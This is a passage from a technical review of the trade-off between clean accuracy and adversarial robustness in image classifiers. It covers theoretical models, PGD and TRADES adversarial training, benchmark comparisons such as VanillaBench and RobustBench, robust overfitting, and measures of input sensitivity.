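Tsipras and colleagues looked for a similar effect in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Changing every pixel by up to ε can change the classifier's weighted sum of pixels by as much as εΣ|wⱼ|, and Σ|wⱼ| is the quantity the Lasso penalises. A pixel is therefore useful to a robust classifier only if its correlation with the label is roughly ε or more. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a threshold, while ordinary training used even pixels that were very weakly correlated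 with the label. An ordinary classifier restricted to a few strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

### Class separation in image datasets

This model may not resemble real images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification, because images of different classes are much further apart than the perturbations that researchers use. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

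| Dataset | Usual perturbation ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs in broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

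All these distances exceed 2ε, although Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images from the last two datasets.

They then prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are separated. If all possible inputs of one class are at least 2r from those of any other, a classifier can assign each input to the class that contains the nearest possible input. A perturbation smaller than r leaves every input closer to its own class than to any other, so this classifier makes no mistakes, with or without the perturbation. It compares the distances to each class divided by r, and these scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

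Tsipras and colleagues' data don't satisfy this condition, because normal distributions overlap and x₁ is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues add that Tsipras and colleagues' bound applies only to perturbations of at least 2η, whereas typical perturbations are small compared with the separation of real images.

However, distances between sampled images cannot show whether a classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. No classifier can be both for Tsipras and colleagues' model, yet any realistic sample from that model would pass the same test. With 40,000 weak features, two examples from opposite classes almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, and at ε = 0.06 the test requires a difference of only 0.12. A small sample in a space with many dimensions is nearly always well separated, even if the underlying distributions overlap.

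The measurements therefore show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the images in these datasets, but one that had simply memorised them would be too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the result extends to all possible images only if the sampled ones are representative. Human vision is probably better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists, since people recognise objects despite tiny changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

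### How far the decision boundary moves

If the classes do overlap, no classifier is perfect, and the *Bayes classifier*, which gives each input its more probable label, has the highest possible clean accuracy. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) compares it with the classifier that has the highest robust accuracy against perturbations of size ε, for two classes and with no restriction on the shape of the boundary between them.

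Their measure, *geometric accuracy*, is based on distance in the input space, not the share of correct answers. Each classifier assigns a region of inputs to the first class. The *Hausdorff distance* between two such regions is the greatest distance from a point in either region to the other region. Morris and colleagues prove that, within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most of order √ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners, and at most of order ε if it is smooth. They assume that the densities of the two classes are continuous and that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

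A one-dimensional example shows how this relates to clean accuracy. 80% of inputs belong to class A and 20% to class B. Class A is normally distributed around 1 and class B around −1, both with standard deviation 1. The most robust classifier has its boundary at −ln 4/(2(1 − ε)).

| ε | Boundary | Distance moved | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.693 | 0 | 88.79% |
| 0.1 | −0.770 | 0.077 | 88.75% |
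| 0.2 | −0.866 | 0.173 | 88.58% |

The boundary moves roughly in proportion to ε, but clean accuracy falls roughly in proportion to ε². Both classes are equally likely at the Bayes boundary and almost equally likely close to it, so putting nearby inputs on the wrong side barely lowers accuracy. The same second-order effect occurs at any smooth minimum.

The theorem can be reconciled with the result of Tsipras and colleagues because its constant depends on the data. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of features, other things being equal. With 40,000 features and ε = 0.06, even a constant of 1 per feature would allow the boundary to move by 2,400, too far for the limit to be useful. The theorem also requires densities, which the feature x₁ lacks because it takes only two values. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues covers classifiers of every kind,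 so it would still apply to a richer family, although Morris and colleagues describe the result as one about linear classifiers.

### When the model family is too simple

In other problems, richer classifiers do remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Preetum Nakkiran constructed a problem in which, according to Morris and colleagues, every linear classifier's robust error plus some fixed power of its clean error is at least 1. A linear classifier's robust error must therefore approach 100% as its clean error approaches zero. Nakkiran concluded that robustness conflicts with simplicity, but not necessarily with accuracy.

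Three points in a plane are enough to show the effect. Suppose that 45% of inputs lie at (−2, 0) and another 45% at (2, 0), both in class A, and the remaining 10% lie at (0, 0.2), in class B. The adversary can move an input by up to 0.5. Any straight line that separates the classes must pass between (0, 0) and (0, 0.2), and so comes within 0.4 of all three points. Such a line has 100% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Labelling everything A gives 90% on both measures. A curve around the class B point can achieve 100% on both, because that point is about 2 units from the other two.

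### When there are too few examples

A family of models may contain one that is both accurate and robust, but there may be too little training data to identify it. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied a problem in which the two classes have normal distributions with opposite means. Robust classification in this problem can require far more examples than ordinary classification. Tsipras and colleagues note that with unlimited data, the problem has classifiers that are both robust and accurate.

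A calculation with 10,000 features shows the reason. Every feature has mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the average as its weights. The adversary can change each feature by 0.5.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | below 0.01% |
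| 5 | almost 100% | about 57% |
| 10 | almost 100% | about 99.6% |

With one example, the weights consist mostly of noise. On clean inputs, the noise in 10,000 weights largely cancels, and the small consistent signal determines the label. The adversary moves each feature against the sign of its weight, so the effects of the noisy weights add up. The classifier withstands this only if the average size of its weights is below 1/ε, which takes about 0.64σ²ε² examples when the noise has standard deviation σ. One example is still enough for clean accuracy as long as σ² is well below √d, so the number of examples needed for robustness alone can grow like √d. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves for a similar model that on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap between ordinary and robust generalisation.

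In this example, training for accuracy alone produced a fragile model. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues showed in 2020 that training for robustness can reduce accuracy, even if the data contain no noise and the true model is perfectly robust. The following regression problem works the same way as theirs. The true weights are (1, 1, 0), and the only training example has features (1, 0, 0) and target 1. The adversary can move inputs along the direction (1, −1, 1), which leaves the true target unchanged because 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. In new data, the three features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 1, 1 and 10.

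| Method | Weights | Mean squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights that fit the example | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Smallest weights that also resist the perturbation | (1, ½, −½) | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (1, 10/11, −1/11) | 0.09 |

Resisting the perturbation brings the second weight closer to its true value, but it also puts weight on the third feature, where an error counts ten times as much. With three suitable examples, all the methods would find the true weights.

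Raghunathan and colleagues proposed robust self-training as a remedy. Among the weights that fit the example and resist the perturbation, it chooses those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. Because the third feature varies widely across those inputs, the method puts little weight on it. In this kind of noiseless linear problem, it can never do worse than the ordinary fit. The true weights also meet both requirements, so moving from the ordinary fit to the closest weights that meet them cannot increase the distance from the truth.

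In the regression problem studied by Javanmard and colleagues, ordinary and worst-case error trade off even with unlimited data, and limited data adds a second trade-off. Javanmard and colleagues calculated both errors exactly for adversarial training when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. With few examples per feature, both errors can be well above the best achievable combination, and they approach it as the number of examples per feature rises. Morris and colleagues' bounds also hold for finite samples, but their theorem requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples for d features, which is 10¹⁵ when d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

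### Three sources of the trade-off

| Source | Examples | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Population: the most accurate classifier or predictor is not the most robust | regression with noisy targets; Tsipras and colleagues' model when ε ≥ 2η | smaller perturbations or more reliable features |
| Model family: a model with both properties exists, but outside the family | Nakkiran's problem; the three points in a plane | a richer family |
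| Finite data: the family contains such a model, but training does not find it | Schmidt and colleagues' problem; Raghunathan and colleagues' regression | more examples, including unlabelled ones |

A drop in clean accuracy after adversarial training could come from any of these. Comparing training and test accuracy helps distinguish them. If a network is accurate and robust on its training images but not on new ones, the model family is rich enough to fit the training set robustly, so limited data is a more likely cause. Yang and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. This pattern doesn't rule out a trade-off in the population, though, because a sufficiently flexible network can fit a separated training set robustly even if the underlying classes overlap.

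## Image classifiers trained against adversarial perturbations

A network that classifies photographs has millions of weights, and no formula gives its best clean or robust accuracy, so researchers have to train such networks and attack them. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, started from a network that correctly labelled 96.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Attacks that changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice, reduced its accuracy to zero.

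After adversarial training, the same network labelled 41.2% of the test images correctly under the strongest attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 85.0%, which was 11.2 percentage points lower than without adversarial training. Much of the research on adversarial training aims to reduce this loss.

### The inner search and the weight update

Adversarial training approximately solves the robust counterpart

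min over w of the average over all examples of [max over δ in Δ of ℓ(w, x + δ, y)].

Here ℓ(w, x + δ, y) is the loss of a model with weights w on the image x altered by δ, where y is the correct label. The uncertainty set Δ usually contains every δ that changes no colour value by more than ε (an ℓ∞ limit), or every δ whose Euclidean length is at most ε (an ℓ2 limit). Researchers rescale colour values from 0–255 to 0–1, so a limit of 8 levels becomes ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

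Madry and colleagues described the standard algorithm in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It searches for harmful perturbations by *projected gradient descent* (PGD). With an ℓ∞ limit, it treats each batch of images as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation within the limit to each image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, and change each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
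3. If the total change to any value now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Treat the altered images as fixed, and move the weights one step downhill on their loss, as in ordinary training.

A typical choice for ε = 8/255 is ten repetitions with α = 2/255. Each weight update then takes eleven gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

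Step 4 does not account for the possibility that changing the weights changes which perturbation is worst. This causes no error if the search has found the single worst perturbation, δ*. A tiny change in the weights then either leaves δ* unchanged or moves it slightly in directions in which the loss is flat, so the worst-case loss changes at the same rate as the loss at δ*.

However, the search may miss δ*. If the loss were linear in the colour values, one step of size ε would reach the exact worst case, but a network's loss is curved and can have many local maxima. Suppose that only one colour value can change, by δ between −8 and 8 levels, and that the loss is 1 + 0.05δ + 0.02δ² − 0.002δ³. The slope at zero is positive, so a search that starts there moves right and ends near δ = 8, with a loss of about 1.66. The worst case is at δ = −8, where the loss is 2.90. A search from a random starting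 point finds it only if that point is below −1.08, which happens 43% of the time.

The inner search therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and tests that use it overestimate robust accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, with PGD. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.8% under a ten-step PGD attack, 50.3% with 100 steps, and 46.7% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Even 46.7% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Adversarial training does not guarantee that a network will withstand every allowed perturbation, whereas a robust solution to a linear program is certain to hold throughout its uncertainty set.

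Because the search takes most of the computing time, researchers have often tried to shorten it to a single large step, but this can fail completely. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe one such failure, called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the training set, accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises and may exceed accuracy on unperturbed images. In one such network, accuracy under single-step attacks dropped sharply for perturbations of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had learned to lower the loss at the distance the training attack reached, but not closer to the image. Teymourian and colleagues recommend varying the step size during training to prevent this.

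### The TRADES objective

A classifier can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. It may already misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify that image correctly but have a decision boundary within reach of the attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

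The boundary error is the share of images that the model labels correctly but that some permitted perturbation can push across the decision boundary. It equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. In one extreme example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label alternates between strips of width ε, and perturbations can be as large as ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no clean error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a clean error of 50% and a robust error of 50%.

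Their method, TRADES, penalises the two errors separately:

min over w of the average of { L(g(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(g(x), g(x′)) }.

Here g(x) is the model's predicted class probabilities, and L is a loss that measures how far they are from a target. The first term rewards correct predictions on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and for its worst perturbed version, whether or not either is correct. The inner search again uses PGD, but it starts from a slightly displaced image because the second term has zero gradient at x′ = x.

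The parameter 1/λ determines how much clean accuracy is lost with TRADES. The method reduces to ordinary training when 1/λ is near zero, and the model gives nearly the same prediction everywhere when 1/λ is very large. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several values of 1/λ, using ε = 0.031, and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
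|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

As 1/λ rises, each additional point of robust accuracy requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and increases robust accuracy by 15, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and increases robust accuracy by only 1. The boundary error falls by 3 points in the second case, but mostly because the model now misclassifies more images even without an attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising 1/λ over the same range reduced clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, probably because the task is easier.

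With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 56.6%, compared with 47.0% for the PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Later experiments on when to stop training, described below, make it unclear how much of the gain in robust accuracy came from the new objective.

### The accuracy gap in VanillaBench

RobustBench tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack and lists their clean and robust accuracy on public leaderboards. It doesn't show how accurate an ordinary model would be, so readers can't see how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust models on four of the leaderboards with ordinary models. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture, which was available for 90 of the 186.

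| Leaderboard | Models | With an exact match | Mean gap, exact matches | Mean gap, including approximate matches | Mean gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 41 | −7.9 | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 9 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 10 | −14.0 | −17.5 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

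All gaps are in percentage points of clean accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The gap is smallest for the ℓ2 leaderboard, where the longest allowed perturbation is much shorter. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

The gaps in the last column are larger because the best ordinary model also differs in architecture, size and training data. On ImageNet, that model is CoCa, with 91.0% accuracy. Of the average gap of 17.9 points, 9.4 separate CoCa from ordinary versions of the robust models' own architectures, so adversarial training can't have caused that part. Bunzel also compared the robust models with ordinary ones that supposedly used no extra data, but the best of these on ImageNet has the same 91.0% accuracy. CoCa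 learned from billions of images outside ImageNet, so the second comparison evidently failed to exclude models trained on extra data.

Where Bunzel had no accuracy for an ordinarily trained version of an architecture, he used that of a related one, which he calls a proxy. The proxy for WideResNet-70-16 is a smaller network with 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is less than the 96.0% he lists for WideResNet-28-10, which is also much smaller than WideResNet-70-16, so he probably understates the accuracy lost to robust training on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, he reports that the most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its proxy. These figures add up to 95.34%, which is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, not CIFAR-100. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the real gap may be closer to 6 points.

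Some of the figure captions also disagree with the tables. According to one caption, no robust model exceeds 64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the average in the tables is 87.5%. Another lists an ordinary reference model for ImageNet at 93.58%, above the best model in the tables. The numbers here come from the tables.

Even the exact matches are imperfect, because different teams trained the robust and ordinary models with different methods. About a quarter of the robust models on the CIFAR ℓ∞ leaderboards used extra training data, which may hide part of the loss in accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang avoided this problem by measuring the same network before and after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, three networks lost 11.2, 11.4 and 15.3 points of accuracy, and the first lost 22.0 points on CIFAR-100. These losses exceed Bunzel's averages, but they come from a single training method without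 extra images.

Adversarial training didn't protect this network against ordinary image damage either. On CIFAR-10 images with severe noise, blur and similar defects, which lie outside the uncertainty set, it lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 69.6%.

### More data, larger networks and mixed classifiers

According to Bunzel's figures, the average clean accuracy of robust models on RobustBench rose from 84.6% for those published in 2020 to 91.4% for those published in 2024 on CIFAR-10, and from 60.3% to 77.4% on ImageNet. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98. Clean and robust accuracy have therefore risen together across the field, although changing the TRADES parameter for a fixed network and training set raises one and lowers the other.

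Extra data is one reason. Raghunathan and colleagues proposed robust self-training for the regression problem discussed earlier, and in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) they also apply it to networks, combining it with TRADES. An ordinary network first predicts labels for additional images, so nobody has to label them by hand. The robust network then learns to reproduce those predictions on both the unaltered and the perturbed images. The additional images can also be synthetic. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues used millions of images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 70.7%.

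*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, examines how far such gains can continue. It fits scaling laws, which are formulas that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the synthetic images. According to these formulas, earlier record models had used more computation than their robustness required. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy with a more efficient combination of network size and data. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that scaling alone cannot improve much on 74% with a practical amount of computation.

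In a small test with human volunteers, they estimated that people would level off near 90% too. Some attacks within the ℓ∞ limit change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. For those images, the uncertainty set is too large, and no classifier should be expected to give the original label. This can happen even though Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are always much more than 2ε apart, because a perturbation can make an image unrecognisable without bringing it close to any real image of another class.

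A third approach leaves both training methods unchanged and mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the robust classifier and 0.4 for the ordinary one. On a clean picture of a cat, the robust classifier wrongly gives "dog" 55% and "cat" 45%, while the ordinary one gives "cat" 100%. The mixture gives "cat" 67% and is correct. If an attack makes the ordinary classifier give "dog" 100%, the mixture is still correct as long as the robust classifier gives "cat" more than 83%. Mixing therefore works best when the robust classifier has high confidence in its correct answers and low confidence in its wrong ones.

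MixedNUTS, which Yatong Bai and colleagues published in 2024, transforms the robust classifier's outputs to exaggerate this difference in confidence. On CIFAR-100, they report that clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points while robust accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Among the models Bunzel compares under the ℓ∞ limit, MixedNUTS has the clean accuracy closest to that of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, at about 95.2%.

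The most robust model on each of the four leaderboards uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features.

| Leaderboard | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.8% | 62.1% |

These records date from 2024. RobustBench had no newer model when Bunzel collected his data in 2026, so we cannot tell from it whether later methods have improved on these records.

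### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers nevertheless claim to ease the trade-off, usually for small networks without extra data. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that an adversarially trained network's raw outputs changed less for attacked images that fooled it than for those that did not. They conclude that adversarial training already makes the outputs for these difficult images too constant, which prevents the decision boundary from moving to a better place. Their method, RPAT, instead encourages the outputs to change in proportion to the perturbation. A simpler explanation for the smaller changes is that an image close to the boundary needs only a small change in output to get the wrong label, so small changes would be common among the failures even if the network had learned all images equally well.

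Wang, Ye and colleagues make a related argument in *Robust Alignment*. They identified training images that a perturbation of only ε/10 could push across the decision boundary. Using much weaker perturbations on these images during training hardly affected robust accuracy and could improve clean accuracy. Their method, RAAT, therefore perturbs such images less. It also adds a penalty that favours smooth changes in the predictions. They compared RAAT with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a PreActResNet-18.

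| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with averaged weights | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| RAAT combined with ReBAT (2026) | 82.76% | 51.65% |

RPAT improves on the two-year-old ReBAT by 0.18 and 0.03 points, which is too little to matter. RAAT gains 0.67 and 0.93 points over ReBAT, but simply averaging the weights during PGD training gives the highest clean accuracy of the four methods. Some of these figures come from the original papers and have no error ranges, so small differences may be due to chance.

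The results for the larger WideResNet-28-10 are averages over three runs. RAAT had a clean accuracy of 87.54% and a robust accuracy of 51.76% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for PGD training. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the gain in robust accuracy was larger, at 2.4 points. A second version, RAAT++, raised robust accuracy to 52.10% but lowered clean accuracy to 82.80%. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has an accuracy of 96.0%, so RAAT loses about 8.5 points of clean accuracy, almost the same as PGD training, but is slightly more robust.

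The method of Wang, Ding and Wang changes only the weights with the largest gradients under attack. In the transformer network that had lost 11.2 points, these were 3.6% of the weights. Compared with updating every weight, the method raised robust accuracy from 41.2% to 41.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 82.6%. With the TRADES objective instead, clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.3. They acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the trade-off.

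### Robust overfitting

Practitioners usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because test accuracy keeps improving or at least does not suffer. With adversarial training, continuing for longer can increase the robust error on test images, which is the share the network misclassifies under attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Madry and colleagues. They reduced the learning rate after 100 passes through the training set and again after 150. The robust error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the adversarial loss on the training images was still falling.

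They found this pattern, which they call *robust overfitting*, on every dataset they tried. The table gives the results for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figure for the end of training is less reliable than the others because it varied greatly over the last five passes. ℓ2 attacks gave the same pattern, although on CIFAR-10 the error rose by only 2.7 points.

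The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Choosing the stopping point with the lowest test error makes the result look too good, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse, so Rice and colleagues also chose it using 1,000 images held back from the training set. On a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose using the test set, so the bias was very small.

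Early stopping also explains much of the apparent advantage of TRADES. Its published robust error, 43.4%, came from a network saved soon after the first reduction in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, had a robust error of 42.3% with the same architecture and attack. The TRADES parameter is still convenient for balancing clean and robust accuracy, but comparing TRADES with a PGD network trained to the end had exaggerated the benefit of the new objective.

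The cause of robust overfitting is less clear than the remedy. The error starts to rise soon after the learning rate is reduced, which suggests that the reduction plays a part. But when Rice and colleagues reduced the rate more gradually, the curves became smoother and the networks still overfitted, with a higher lowest error than after a sudden reduction. Network size doesn't explain the overfitting either. Wider networks had lower robust test errors both at their best point and at the end of training, but the difference between those two errors remained large.

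Early stopping gave lower errors than training to the end with penalties on large weights, cutout (which blanks out part of each image) or mixup (which blends pairs of images). Only extra data brought a clear improvement. With 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the error fluctuated a lot but no longer rose steadily, and stopping at the best point gave an error of 40.2%.

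This result supports an explanation based on limited data. A network that keeps fitting the details of its training images may acquire noisy weights, like those in the earlier example with 10,000 features. The noise would have little effect on its clean accuracy but a much larger effect on its robust accuracy.

Other explanations concern the training process, and Wang and Liu summarise several. One is that the network memorises difficult perturbed images whose labels it cannot learn otherwise, in which case softer labels would be a suitable remedy. The ReBAT paper describes training as a game between the network and the attacker that can become unbalanced, so its method either restricts the network's learning or strengthens the attack. Another method also perturbs the weights during training to find weights around which the loss is flatter. These explanations are compatible with one another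 and with the shortage of data, since a network trained on more images has less opportunity to memorise each one.

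## Networks that fit their training data exactly

Robust overfitting affects networks trained on attacked images. Ordinary training has no adversary and often continues until the network labels every training example correctly. *Interpolation* means fitting every training example exactly, including any noise. Whether interpolation makes a network more or less sensitive to its input depends partly on how sensitivity is measured, because some measures change even when the decision boundary does not move.

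### Scaling the weights of a logistic classifier

A logistic classifier computes the score wᵀx and predicts its sign. If the correct label is y = ±1, the margin m = y·wᵀx is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Now multiply all the weights by k. The margin becomes km, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has length

kσ(−km)‖w‖, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

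The factor k grows steadily, but σ(−km) shrinks exponentially once km is large. For a correctly classified input, the gradient therefore rises until km is about 1.28 and then falls towards zero. The decision boundary, wᵀx = 0, is the same for every k, so the distance from x to the boundary remains |wᵀx|/‖w‖.

The table is for an input with m = 1 and weights of length 1. In the last column, an attack has moved the input 1.1 towards the boundary, which puts it just across.

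| k | Loss | Input gradient of the loss | Lipschitz constant of the score | Distance to the boundary | Loss after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 10 | 1 | 1.31 |

The classifier with k = 10 is almost 600 times less sensitive than the original when measured by the gradient of its loss, but ten times more sensitive when measured by the Lipschitz constant of its score. For all three classifiers, a perturbation must be longer than 1 to change the decision. When the decision does change, the classifier with the best fit has the highest loss, because it is the most confident in the wrong label.

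For a misclassified input, m is negative, and the gradient grows almost in proportion to k instead of shrinking. With m = −1, it rises from 0.73 at k = 1 to 10 at k = 10.

Ordinary training has a similar effect. Once a linear classifier separates the classes, larger weights always lower the loss, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector w. It also slowly turns w towards the direction that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example, and only this turning can make the classifier harder to fool.

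### Input gradients and test accuracy

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) investigated whether networks with smaller input gradients are more accurate on new images. They computed the Frobenius norm of the *Jacobian*, the matrix of slopes of every class probability with respect to every input value, and averaged this norm over the test images. If one adds weak random noise to an input, the mean squared change in the probabilities is the noise variance times the squared norm. The norm therefore measures average sensitivity rather than sensitivity to the worst perturbation.

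They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer, and ran smaller experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Among networks that fitted all or nearly all of their training labels, those with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy on all four datasets. Training loss predicted generalisation poorly. Of the 2,160 networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, the one that generalised best had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some that generalised worse.

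In one comparison, each pair of networks had identical settings, but one network learned the true CIFAR-10 labels and the other learned random labels. Both reached 100% training accuracy, yet the network with random labels consistently had the larger Jacobian norm, meaning its output was more sensitive to small changes in the input. Random labels often differ between similar images, so a network can fit them only if its output changes steeply over short distances.

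Sensitivity also varied across the input space. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm of an MNIST network along an ellipse through three training images. The norm dropped sharply near each image but stayed about the same along random ellipses far from the data.

The Jacobian norm is less informative about individual images. Novak and colleagues calculate that if the slopes of the raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, were similar everywhere, the gradient of the correct class's probability p would be roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99 or 0.01, so a confident mistake looks as stable as a confident correct answer. Some misclassified test images did have Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images. The slopes of the raw outputs predicted test accuracy less well than the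 Jacobian norm did, so part of the correlation may come from the networks' confidence, as in the logistic example.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the result to convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and found that sensitivity to random noise predicts test loss even when measured before training. An untrained network has not fitted anything, so some of the correlation must come from the network's design.

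### Measurements during training

Comparisons of finished networks don't show how sensitivity changes as the fit improves. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, describes the evolution of the Lipschitz constant during training as an open problem. It discusses a recent mathematical model of this evolution, but the model tracks an upper bound on the constant. This bound is calculated from the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, and the true constant may be much smaller.

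Several papers have instead measured accuracy under attack at different stages of ordinary training, with conflicting results. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025), networks learned to classify scientific papers in the citation datasets Cora and CiteSeer. Clean accuracy rose until it levelled off, but accuracy under attack peaked earlier and then fell. The paper recommends stopping training near that peak, where clean accuracy is already close to its final value.

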